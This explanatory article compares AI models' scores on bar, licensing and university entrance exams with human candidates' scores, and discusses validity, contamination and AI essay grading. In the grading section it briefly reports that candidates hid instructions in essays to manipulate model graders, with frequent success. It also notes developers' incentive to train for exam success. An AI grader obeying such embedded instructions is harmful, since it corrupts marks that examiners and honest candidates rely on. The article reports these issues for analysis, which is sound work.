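# AI models and professional entrance exams: how they score against human candidates, and what that means for exam design

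## What entrance and licensing exams measure, and how a machine's score is compared with a person's

Many professions admit people by examination. Lawyers sit bar exams, doctors sit licensing papers and then compete for training posts, and accountants work through a long series of papers. Civil services and elite universities also test applicants. Researchers now give the same exams to large language models, AI systems that learn to write from enormous amounts of text and that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models pass most of the exams they have been tried on, and on some they outscore the best human candidates. How much these results mean depends on what examiners designed the exam to do and how closely the model's attempt resembled a person's.

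### Licensing exams and selection exams

A licensing exam decides who may practise a profession, and everyone who reaches its fixed cut score passes. Anyone who wants to operate a nuclear reactor in the United States, for example, must score at least 80% on a written exam, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not round 79.6% up. Cut scores are based on minimum competence. *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which develops bar exams for US states, describes minimum competence as the threshold of knowledge and skill that a beginner needs to practise safely and effectively.

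A selection exam ranks candidates to fill a limited number of places. In Spain, doctors who want to become specialists sit a yearly exam and then choose training posts in order of rank. How good a score is depends on how the other candidates did.

The difference affects how examiners write the exams. In the handbook chapter *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, US testing specialists Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) explain that a licensing exam needs to be precise around the cut score, and that its scores aren't designed to distinguish between the people who pass or to predict how well they will do at work. A selection exam has to distinguish between candidates all the way up the scale. So when somebody reports that a model beat 90% of candidates on a licensing exam, they are ranking it with a test designed to decide who passes.

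Examiners usually set the cut score by judgement. In the most common procedure, the modified Angoff method, a panel of practitioners estimates what share of barely qualified candidates would answer each question correctly. Each panellist adds up their estimates, and the average of these totals is the cut score. The panel is predicting what people will find hard, but a model may get different questions wrong, so a machine and a person with the same passing score may know different things. Spain's exams allow a close comparison of the questions each gets wrong.

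### From a score to a judgement about a person

Every exam is meant to measure some ability or knowledge, called its construct. Examiners don't observe the construct directly but infer it from the candidate's answers, and validity is how far the evidence supports that inference. Part of the evidence can be predictive validity, which is how well exam scores predict later performance, such as in professional practice.

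The measurement theorist Michael Kane breaks the argument from an exam score to a decision into four steps, all of which must hold, and Margolis and colleagues apply them to licensing. If a candidate answers 42 of 50 questions correctly, the first step is that the examiners marked the answers correctly and under standard conditions. The second is generalisation, meaning that the candidate would do about as well on another 50 questions from the same field. The third is extrapolation from doing well on the questions to doing well at work. The last is the use of the score, here to decide whether to grant a licence.

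The evidence is thinnest for extrapolation. An ideal study would compare how people who passed and people who failed perform in practice, but those who fail a licensing exam aren't allowed to practise. Researchers therefore rely on less direct comparisons, many of them in medicine.

The argument also relies on facts about people that the exam doesn't record. Licensing bodies typically require a course of study and some supervised experience as well as the exam, and a person who can answer questions on reactor cooling has usually learned much else along the way. A model that gives the same 42 answers has no such background, so anyone who wants to call it competent needs a separate argument for extrapolating from its score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning. It treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, and argues that researchers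 should state the conclusion they want to draw before they gather evidence for it.

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report results on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) as if the score were the capability itself. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science Topics* (2026) is more cautious. It presents its scores as evidence of performance on the questions and does not claim that they show competence.

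### How a model sits an exam

To test a model on an exam, somebody copies out the questions and sends them to it. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, did this with 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers. They extracted each question, its options and its marks from the published files, checked the result by hand, and extracted the pictures separately. They sent the model each question with an instruction to reply with only the best option or options. They then compared the replies with the official key and counted 65% as a pass, as the board does for people. Because models can answer the same question differently on different runs, the researchers used the most predictable setting where the software allowed it, and elsewhere ran the questions three times and averaged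 the results.

The researchers left out the essay questions in the expert-level exams. Essays have no answer key, so anyone who includes them needs human graders or a second model to do the grading.

Models avoid much of what makes an exam hard for people. They don't get tired, and they had no time limit, though Ul Haq and Cabot excluded a few that took too long to reply. For human candidates, the testing board recommends about a minute for a question of pure recall and four minutes for one that needs analysis. A time limit can be part of what an exam measures. Margolis and colleagues remark that if a layperson could pass a licensing exam by looking up answers for as long as they liked, passing would mean nothing. A model has absorbed a great deal of reference material in training, and nobody has settled how to account for that when comparing its score with a person's.

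### What can change the comparison

Whether AI passes an exam depends on the model. Ul Haq and Cabot tested 60 models, released up to the end of 2025, on 30 exams. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5 and a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30. The best open-weight model (one that its developer publishes for anyone to run), Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, passed 27, and a few small models passed none. Results can differ even between near-identical models. Another version of GPT-5 passed 29, failing only the exam for testers in the gambling industry, with a score of 64.2%.

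Contamination is the presence of exam questions or answers in a model's training data. The human equivalent is a candidate who has seen the paper in advance, which Margolis and colleagues treat as something that can change the construct being measured. Contamination is harder to rule out with models. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that traces of test material are extremely difficult to remove from training data, and that developers who compete on published scores may have an incentive to train for exam success. Sample exams on a public website, such as the testing board's, are an obvious risk. One check is to swap in synonyms and reorder the options without changing a question's meaning. A model that only remembered the originals should do worse on the altered versions. Ul Haq and Cabot prepared 515 questions altered in this way.

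A model's attempt can also be closed-book or open-book. Some researchers let the model search the web, or give it reference passages with each question, on exams that people sit from memory. Essay scores depend heavily on who marks the essays, whether the markers apply the official standard, and whether they know that a machine wrote the answer. If researchers leave out the questions with pictures, the model's exam is different from the one people sit.

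A percentile is the share of a group of test-takers who scored below a given score, so it depends on which group is used. People resitting after a failure tend to score lower than first-time candidates, so the same score gives a higher percentile among resitters. Critics later disputed the well-known bar exam percentile of OpenAI's GPT-4 on these grounds.

### A reactor-operator exam

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave a model the general engineering part of the NRC's written exam, which has 50 four-choice questions on reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components. They used all fourteen exam papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of two reactor types, and applied the NRC's 80% rule to each paper separately.

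The model was Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that is small enough to run on one workstation. It was chosen because nuclear utilities are often not allowed to send plant data to another company's servers, which rules out the strongest commercial models.

As released, Gemma answered 51.94% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and passed no paper. Hwang and colleagues link the low initial score to the model's small size and the scarcity of public text. The web has plenty of text on medicine and law, but reactor knowledge is mostly in regulatory filings, manuals and procedures that are private or hard to find. They didn't test a larger model on the same papers, so the explanation about size relies on other people's results. The explanation about scarce text has better support, because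 a modest amount of the right text helped a lot.

They supplied it in two ways, fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen material, here 3,577 questions from the NRC's own question banks, each with a step-by-step explanation written by a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Retrieval means searching reference books, here handbooks that the NRC recommends to candidates, and putting the best-matching passages in front of each question, which makes the exam open-book.

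| Set-up | Questions right | Papers passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma as released | 51.94% | 0 of 14 |
| As released, with handbook passages (better of two search methods) | 64.56% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, no handbooks | 75.61% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, with handbook passages (better of two search methods) | 79.77% | 8 of 14 |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement, and the model never passed an exam paper with the handbooks alone. The best set-up scored almost exactly the pass mark, with a 95% confidence interval from 76.6% to 82.6%, so the overall percentage doesn't show whether the model is above or below the mark. Hwang and colleagues prefer to count papers passed, since a candidate passes or fails on a single sitting, not on an average over seven years. They concede that nobody would call a person who passed 8 of 14 sittings reliably qualified.

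Contamination was a real risk because the NRC took 40 of each paper's 50 questions from the banks. The researchers removed from the training material every bank question whose wording matched one on the papers. Some near-duplicates remained, but the score barely changed when they also left out 93 exam questions that resembled something in the training set (79.80%, with 9 papers passed). This check cannot detect whether Google had trained Gemma on the public papers, though a model that had memorised them would probably not have scored as low as 52%. Removing the matching questions also made the test stricter for the machine than for people, who could study the published banks and see four-fifths of the paper in advance, a share equal to the pass mark.

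### Passing, beating people and doing the job

People who report AI exam results often conflate four claims: that the model passes, beats the average candidate, beats the best candidate, and could do the job. Showing that a model passes only requires comparing its score on a complete exam with the real cut score. Showing that it beats the average requires data on a reference group of candidates. A model can beat the average and still fail an exam that most candidates fail, or score well below average and still pass one that most candidates pass. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that "superhuman" in AI research can mean no more than a score above average human accuracy.

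Researchers can show that a model beat the best candidate only if they have the top human score on the same exam paper, marked by the same rules. Even then, the comparison favors the model, because each person gets one attempt while researchers can try many models and report only the best score. The claim makes most sense for selection exams, where rank matters even among the highest scorers.

An exam score alone does not show whether a model could do the job. The exam that Hwang and colleagues used has no questions on regulations, technical specifications or emergency procedures, and human candidates must also take a written exam on their particular plant and an operating test. The researchers' best set-up got one question in five wrong. They recommend using such a model only as an assistant that finds and cross-checks material while a licensed operator makes the decisions.

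### What exams are for

Exams also have an economic role. Clients and patients can rarely judge a lawyer or a doctor beforehand, and a bad one can do lasting harm, so a licence assures the public that somebody independent has checked the practitioner's competence. By one estimate that Margolis and colleagues cite, more than 1,100 occupations in the United States require a licence. Licensing also benefits existing practitioners by limiting competition. Medieval guilds set entry rules largely to control trade, and experienced practitioners today may want a higher cut score for the same reason.

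A ministry with a hundred posts and thousands of applicants uses an exam to decide who gets a place. It wants evidence of ability and effort, and exam scores provide it because they are hard to fake. A candidate who hasn't studied for years would have to find an impostor and risk getting caught. An AI model that produces good answers in seconds makes faking easy wherever candidates can use one during the exam.

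Once a machine can pass an exam, the people who run the exam or rely on it have three questions to answer. The first is what the machine's score shows, given the conditions of the attempt. The second is whether examiners can still know that an answer is the candidate's own, since a credential means little, as Margolis and colleagues stress, unless the person named on it earned it. The third is whether the profession still needs people to have the tested ability. The US architects' licensing body faced this third question before chatbots existed, and dropped a set of tasks that candidates had to complete in simplified design software, partly because in real offices the work had passed to other people.

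## Law exams in the United States and Poland

The best-known AI exam result is GPT-4's on the American bar exam. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Later work did not overturn the pass, but it found that the top-10% ranking holds only against a weak group of test-takers and relies on essay marks that were not awarded by the official procedure.

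### How the Uniform Bar Exam builds a score

Most US states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which a new exam is starting to replace. The UBE has three parts. The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) has 200 multiple-choice questions and takes six hours. The Multistate Essay Examination has six essay questions and takes three hours. The Multistate Performance Test also takes three hours and has two performance tasks, which imitate a lawyer's work, such as writing a memo from a supplied file of facts and law.

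The maximum score is 400 points, 200 for the MBE and 200 for the two written parts together. Each state sets its own cut score, and 270 is the most common. All of these points are scaled. For the MBE, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) converts the number of right answers into a score on the 200-point scale. State graders mark the written answers, and the state then adjusts those marks to have about the same average and spread as the MBE scores. For example, if the MBE average is 144 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 18 points, a candidate whose written marks are one standard deviation above the writing average gets 162 for the written half.

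A candidate's written score on the bar exam depends on how well the other candidates wrote. GPT-4 did not take the exam alongside them, so its testers had to estimate the score bar graders would have given it.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo gave GPT-4 the exam. It answered about 76% of the MBE questions correctly, which converts to a scaled score of 158. Lawyers on the team compared its written answers with the "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes after a sitting, and scored them at 140. The total of 298 (sometimes reported as 297) is 28 points above the usual passing score.

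The percentile was much less well supported. OpenAI's technical report cited sources for its percentiles on other exams but gave none for the bar exam. The only explanation was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which said they had used a recent sitting's percentile chart that was "generally available online". NCBE publishes no percentiles for the UBE. The charts in circulation came from Illinois, which released them for its own similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019.

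GPT-4's much lower scores on other writing tests were another reason for doubt, because half of the UBE is writing. OpenAI reported that the model scored at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants.

### One score, four percentiles

In 2024 Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalculated the percentile against four reference groups. The choice of group matters. Suppose, for example, that ten people take the exam in February and ten in July, and that two of the July candidates, who scored 250 and 268, are retaking it after failing.

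| Invented reference group | Scores | Below 298 | Percentile of 298 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | 230, 240, 245, 255, 262, 265, 272, 280, 290, 305 | 9 of 10 | 90th |
| July candidates | 250, 255, 266, 268, 278, 285, 292, 301, 310, 320 | 7 of 10 | 70th |
| July first-timers | 255, 266, 278, 285, 292, 301, 310, 320 | 5 of 8 | 63rd |
| July first-timers who passed (270 or more) | 278, 285, 292, 301, 310, 320 | 3 of 6 | 50th |

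The real groups follow much the same pattern as the invented ones. The Illinois chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, so GPT-4's 298 comes close to the claimed figure there. But most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. In Illinois in February 2021, repeaters made up 426 of the 710 candidates. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. February scores are still lower than July scores. NCBE (2026) reported a national MBE average of 131.2 for February 2026, while TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) gives a July average of 140.7.

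Martínez next used the Illinois chart for a July sitting, when most new graduates take the exam. On that chart, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

July candidates also include repeaters, who make up about 23% of them nationally and score some 16 points lower on the MBE. No chart exists for first-timers alone, so Martínez had to estimate one. NCBE gives the average first-time MBE score as 143.8. Because states scale the written half to match, he assumed the same average there, which makes 287.6 for the whole exam. He also assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and took the share of candidates below the cut score from New York's results. That share and the average determine the width of the curve, and his figures imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which is higher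 than 62% of a normal distribution.

Finally, Martínez compared GPT-4 only with candidates who passed. Of 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score below GPT-4's 298, and on the same assumptions about 30 of those 62 fail. Of the 70 who pass, 32 score below GPT-4, or about 46%. Martínez gives 45% in his detailed results and 48% in his summary.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
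| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that depend on the bell curve and on a written average that NCBE does not publish. They would have to be very wrong for the 90th percentile to be right, since the July chart gives the 68th without any modelling. Which row matters depends on the claim. Some newspapers wrote that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of lawyers. People who fail don't become lawyers, so the last row is the one to check that claim against, and there GPT-4 is slightly below the middle.

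Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over 50 runs, almost exactly the original figure. Changing the prompt made more difference. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored instruction. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on the MBE.

### How the researchers marked the essays

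The written score of 140 is the weakest number in the original result. State bar graders mark each essay against a detailed sheet showing which points earn credit. Before grading, they train and mark 30 practice essays blind to check that they all apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues reported no such sheet and no training in bar grading, and their marking was not blind at first. Their standard of comparison was also unclear, because Maryland's examiners describe the representative answers as neither average nor necessarily perfect and don't say what scores those answers received.

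Katz and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in their paper. They had sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own. They accepted that essay marking always varies, but argued that using several reviewers and official sample answers made it unlikely that any error was large enough to change the pass.

That is a good defence of the pass, since GPT-4 would have failed only if its written score were 28 points too high, which Martínez also thought implausible. It is a much weaker defence of the percentile, since if the score were just 9 points too high, GPT-4's writing would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th.

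In 2023, GPT-4 beat most candidates on multiple-choice law questions, but its written answers were no better than average even when marked generously. Researchers found the same pattern in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam and did badly on the drafting stage. Official examiners did not mark the models' work as they would a candidate's in either case, but an exam in Poland came closer to this.

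### The exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber

The National Appeal Chamber (also translated as the National Board of Appeal) rules on disputes over public contracts, such as a company's complaint that a city wrongly rejected its bid. It recruits lawyers through an exam. In 2025 there were 13 places, and applicants needed a professional legal qualification and five years' experience. Candidates take a knowledge test of 50 single-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment on an invented case, and finally attend an interview.

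Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the first two stages of the exam: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller open model developed in Poland. The Public Procurement Office, which supports the Chamber, had started the project to learn whether such models could help its adjudicators. The researchers ran the test after the human candidates had finished, without having seen the exam paper. They kept to the candidates' time limits and submitted the unaltered output of a single run, which the official committee marked.

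To prepare, the researchers tested the models on 249 questions from earlier years, first without documents, then with relevant statutes attached to each question, and then with a larger research system that also searched past rulings and legal commentary. The research system did best, raising GPT-4.1's score from 77.9% to 88.4%, so they used it in the real exam, but it hardly helped there.

| Model | No documents | Statutes attached | Research system (the official attempt) |
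| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 84% | 74% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64% | 54% | 40% |
| Bielik 2.6 | 64% | 78% | 70% |

Claude scored 40% partly because it ran out of time. The research system called the model many times for each question, and Anthropic limits how fast customers can make calls, so Claude answered only 30 questions, 20 of them correctly. In the version without documents, GPT-4.1 and Claude also couldn't work through a question before answering, because the researchers asked for a single letter and left room for only a few words. The committee had expected more than 90%, and its members supposed that a person with all the statutes at hand would have scored perfectly.

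The models did far worse on the written judgment. To pass, a candidate needs 50 points out of 100 and no cardinal error, a mistake serious enough to fail the paper by itself. The committee gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and would have disqualified all three for cardinal errors. Each model got the composition of the judging panel wrong. Claude cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 produced the most convincing document, but the committee found that it had invented a legal problem that was not in the case. All three scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, even though the research system had given them access to earlier rulings, which the human candidates did not have.

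The models did the routine work well but failed at deciding which rule governed the facts and at justifying the choice. When GPT-4.1 extracted details such as dates, fees and time limits from 101 real case descriptions, it was right about 98% of the time.

The committee's marks call for caution because it graded the models' work separately from the candidates' and so probably knew that machines had written it. Karp and colleagues also do not report the human candidates' marks, so the results show that the models failed but not how far they scored below the candidates.

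The researchers then tested whether a model could have done the marking. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to score the same three judgments.

| Judgment written by | Committee | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o and the committee gave similar marks for style. Almost the whole gap between their marks came from substance. GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, while the committee gave none. The disqualifying errors don't explain the difference, because the committee scored every category despite them. GPT-4o also gave almost the same marks to the best judgment and to one that the committee found close to unintelligible.

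Nobody appears to have published a later attempt at this exam. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed AI graders of legal writing up to October 2026 and lists no other study of the exam. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) uses Polish legal exam papers, but only to test how well search systems find the right provision, not whether a model can apply it. The failure on the Polish exam is therefore a result for models from the first half of 2025, tested on a demanding and specialised national law.

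### Newer models on bar questions and essays

Newer models score well above GPT-4 on multiple choice. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multistate bar questions. They therefore scored 88% to 94%, compared with 76% for GPT-4. Descrybe sells a legal AI product and ran the test to show that its product does better, so it had no reason to inflate the other models' scores.

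The longest-running comparison on essay exams comes from the University of Maryland, where Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues give new models their own final exams and grade the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned grades from D to B+. In spring 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B (*AI Gets Its First Law School A+*, The Faculty Lounge, 2025). The professors attributed the B, in administrative law, to a Supreme Court decision that overturned a central doctrine after o3's training had ended.

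A year later the professors tried GPT-5.5, which got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). They call this "far short of superhuman" and suggest that progress on law exams may have stalled, but warn that the sample is small. With only eight grades a year, chance can affect the results a lot. A grading curve is also a poor measure of progress at this level, because a model that already gets an A+ in a course can't get a higher grade there, however much it improves.

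Professors who grade their own exams may also recognise the machine's answers. A mock exam in Thailand avoided that problem. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained bar examiners write new essay questions on partnership and company law, so no model could have seen them. Forty-two people preparing for the Thai bar exam answered by hand, without aids, in up to three hours. The researchers copied eight models' answers into the same kind of booklet and mixed them with the human answers. The examiners did not know that any of the candidates were machines.

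The people averaged 12.0 points out of 30 and the models 13.1. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20 each, one point below the best person, and GPT-5.4 Pro got 16. These three models reached the usual pass mark of 15, as did 15 of the 42 people. The other five models scored between 8 and 12. Most of the models did worst on the question that required separating the rules partners set among themselves from the partners' liability to outsiders. Three models scored 0 or 1 on it, though Gemini scored 9. The exam had only three questions, each marked by one examiner, so the ranking of individual models could easily change on another exam.

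In India, the strongest human candidates still outscored a 2025 model on written law papers. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), five graders compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on three papers with human answers. All five gave the human answers the higher total, by 9 to 50 points.

### Contract questions for sixteen law professors

The most favourable result for AI legal writing comes from a study that did not use exam questions. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) asked 16 US professors of contract law to write questions of the kind that students bring to office hours. The researchers chose 40 of them, some about a case or a rule, some about policy, and some that asked the student to apply rules to invented facts. The professors then wrote brief answers to their colleagues' questions, generally without looking anything up.

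Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. NotebookLM answers from documents that the user supplies, in this case the casebook that all the professors taught from. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure and removed the names. The professors then read pairs of answers and chose the one they would rather give a student.

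Law professors preferred the AI answer in 75.33% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers as potentially misleading to students or harmful to learning. According to Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, all of the professors preferred the AI answers overall, the least enthusiastic in 56% of cases. The best professor's answers did about as well as the AI's, and the weakest professor's answers won only 3% of comparisons.

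The researchers measured stylistic features such as length, clarity and confidence of tone, and these accounted for only part of the preference for the AI answers. The preference also wasn't limited to questions that rewarded memory. Gemini won 74% of the comparisons on questions about invented facts, which bar essays also use, and 77% on questions that involved recalling cases and statutes.

The conditions favoured the AI models. The professors answered quickly from memory, so they weren't doing their best work, and a lawyer advising a client would look things up. The 16 professors came disproportionately from the highest-ranked schools, so they don't represent the whole profession. The study measured which answers professors prefer, not what students learn from them.

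GPT-4's results suggested that models could recall legal rules but wrote about them less well than most lawyers. That is no longer true of the best models on short answers and exam essays about widely taught law. In Maryland they write at the level of top students, in Thailand they came close to the best of 42 candidates, and the contract professors preferred their explanations to those of colleagues. Models may still do less well than most lawyers on long documents under specialised national law, since the Polish judgments are the only direct test of this and no one has repeated it with newer models. None of these studies had trained bar graders mark a current model's UBE essays, so there is no up-to-date figure to compare with GPT-4's 42nd percentile on the written parts.

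### Models as graders of legal essays

Essays are slow to mark, and once models could write passing answers, researchers asked whether models could also grade essays. Human graders, the standard for comparison, are less consistent than one might expect. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

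Against that standard, some model graders do well. *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, covers 205 student scripts from four US law school finals in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. When GPT-5 used the professors' marking guides, its grades had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.93 with theirs (1 would mean that the two sets of grades rise and fall exactly together). The paper reports that agreement sometimes approached that of a professor regrading their own exams after some time.

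AI grading improves most with a marking guide written for the particular question, though the gain isn't guaranteed. On a German public-law exam, giving GPT-5 the sample solution and the point scheme raised its agreement with the instructor from 0.58 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same additions lowered the agreement of the next version, GPT-5.1.

This may partly explain why the Polish grader graded so inaccurately. GPT-4o had the correct analysis of the case, but the criteria were general headings, such as 30 points for factual analysis, with no list of the steps this case required. GPT-4o was also an older model, and it was grading text written by other models, which AI graders tend to favour. No one has tested which of these factors mattered most.

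High correlation can also hide a serious error. As Nagl points out, a grader's scores could correlate perfectly with the examiners' and still all be three points too high. That would not change a ranking, but in a licensing exam it would pass people who should fail.

The Thai researchers found a subtler problem when they had 26 models and the three examiners mark the same 15 answers. In three answers to one question, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, and the official regulation doesn't specify how to mark that. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. Of the models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently marked as low as the strict examiner. On the 10 answers to the other two questions, a panel of three leading models was exactly as consistent as the three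 examiners. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that when models agree with one another more than people do, they may be leaving out a legitimate minority view. Selecting a grader for its agreement with the average examiner makes this more likely.

Candidates could also try to cheat an automatic grader by hiding instructions in their answers. In tests of graders that use a marking guide, this worked in 56.9% of attempts on average.

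Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using models to give students feedback and to assist examiners, but not to replace an examiner when the grade counts. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who has studied AI grading, will not let a model do the first marking, even as an assistant. He told the ABA Journal that students expect a human to grade their exams and should have a say before that changes. German law requires examiners to read and evaluate every script themselves, so a model there can only propose a mark.

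## Selection exams in Japan, India and Iran

National universities and civil services use selection exams on a far larger scale than Poland's appeal chamber does. Japanese researchers have been trying since 2011 to build a machine that can pass their country's hardest entrance exam.

### The Todai Robot Project

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) began a ten-year project to build a program that could win a place at the University of Tokyo (Todai). NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives two targets: a high score by 2016 on the National Center Test, the multiple-choice exam that universities across Japan then shared, and a pass on the University of Tokyo's own exam in 2021. The project's larger purpose was to reunite AI research, which had split into separate fields since the 1980s. An entrance exam suited this purpose because answering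 the questions takes both language processing and stored knowledge.

Separate teams worked on different subjects. Fujitsu's laboratories supplied core members of the mathematics team, whose programs translated the wording of a problem into formulas and solved them with computer algebra. To compare the programs with students, the project entered them in mock exams run by commercial cram schools. Fujitsu (2013) announced the first, from Yoyogi Seminar.

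Fujitsu (2016) reported that by November 2016, AI programs had earned a deviation value of 76.2 on a mock University of Tokyo mathematics paper and 59.0 in physics on a mock Center Test. A deviation value is a score rescaled so that the average candidate gets 50 and one standard deviation is 10 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a candidate with 76.2 is ahead of more than 99% of the others, and one with 59.0 is ahead of about 82%.

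The project gave up on getting into the university that same month. According to The Japan Times (2016), its overall results were almost the same as the year before and too low for admission. The director, Noriko Arai, explained that AI was bad at questions that require a broad grasp of meaning. The programs could solve an equation once they had it, but often couldn't work out what a question required. NII moved on to studying the skills that written answers require, and reports that the telecoms company NTT continued to work on the English papers.

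### Tokyo and Kyoto in 2026

Applicants to the University of Tokyo first take the Common Test, which has replaced the Center Test, and then sit written papers set by the university. The final mark is out of 550, with 110 points for the Common Test and 440 for the written papers. Applicants choose one of six streams, three in the humanities and three in science. The most competitive is Science III, which leads to medicine and had 375 applicants for 97 places in 2025, by the university's own count (東京大学, 2025).

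In 2026 LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that helps businesses adopt AI, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking images of that year's entrance exams for the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University, including Kyoto's law and medicine exams. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large cram-school chain, marked the written answers. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reports the totals for both universities.

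| Exam | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Best successful human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo, science papers | 503 of 550 | 453 (Science III) |
| Tokyo, humanities papers | 452 of 550 | 434 (Humanities III) |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 |

Kawaijuku's teachers, who know the exam well, marked GPT-5.2's answers, while the university's examiners marked the human candidates' answers. Nobody involved has described the marking as blind. The science result would be wrong only if the teachers had given GPT-5.2 about 50 points too many, or 11% of the written marks, which is unlikely. The 18-point lead in the humanities is only 4% of the written marks, and a stricter marker could have removed it.

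GPT-5.2 did best in subjects with definite answers. It got full marks in mathematics at both universities and more than 90% in physics and chemistry, but only 25% in Tokyo's world history paper. The markers said it knew the material but connected its points poorly, and it lost further marks for exceeding the length limits, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 80% on the history paper, beat GPT-5.2 on the humanities total and scored 496 in science. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed in every stream.

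ChatGPT's mark changed most in mathematics, rising from 38 out of 120 on the science paper in 2025 to 120 in 2026, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026). Teachers who marked in both years said the 2025 answers had lost marks through mistakes and missing steps in the written explanations, while the 2026 answers were much closer to the model solutions. Without the extra 82 points, GPT-5.2 would have scored 421 and finished 32 points behind the top human candidate instead of ahead.

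### A second test with a different winner

Nagase (ナガセ), which runs the Toshin cram schools, tested three models separately and described its method in *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026). Staff gave the models the written papers as soon as the exams ended on each of the two days, so that answers would not yet be circulating online. They typed out the questions, supplied only the figures as images, and, where the paper didn't state a character limit, worked one out from the number of lines on the answer sheet. They marked the answers using their own solutions and marking scheme, which they drew up the same day.

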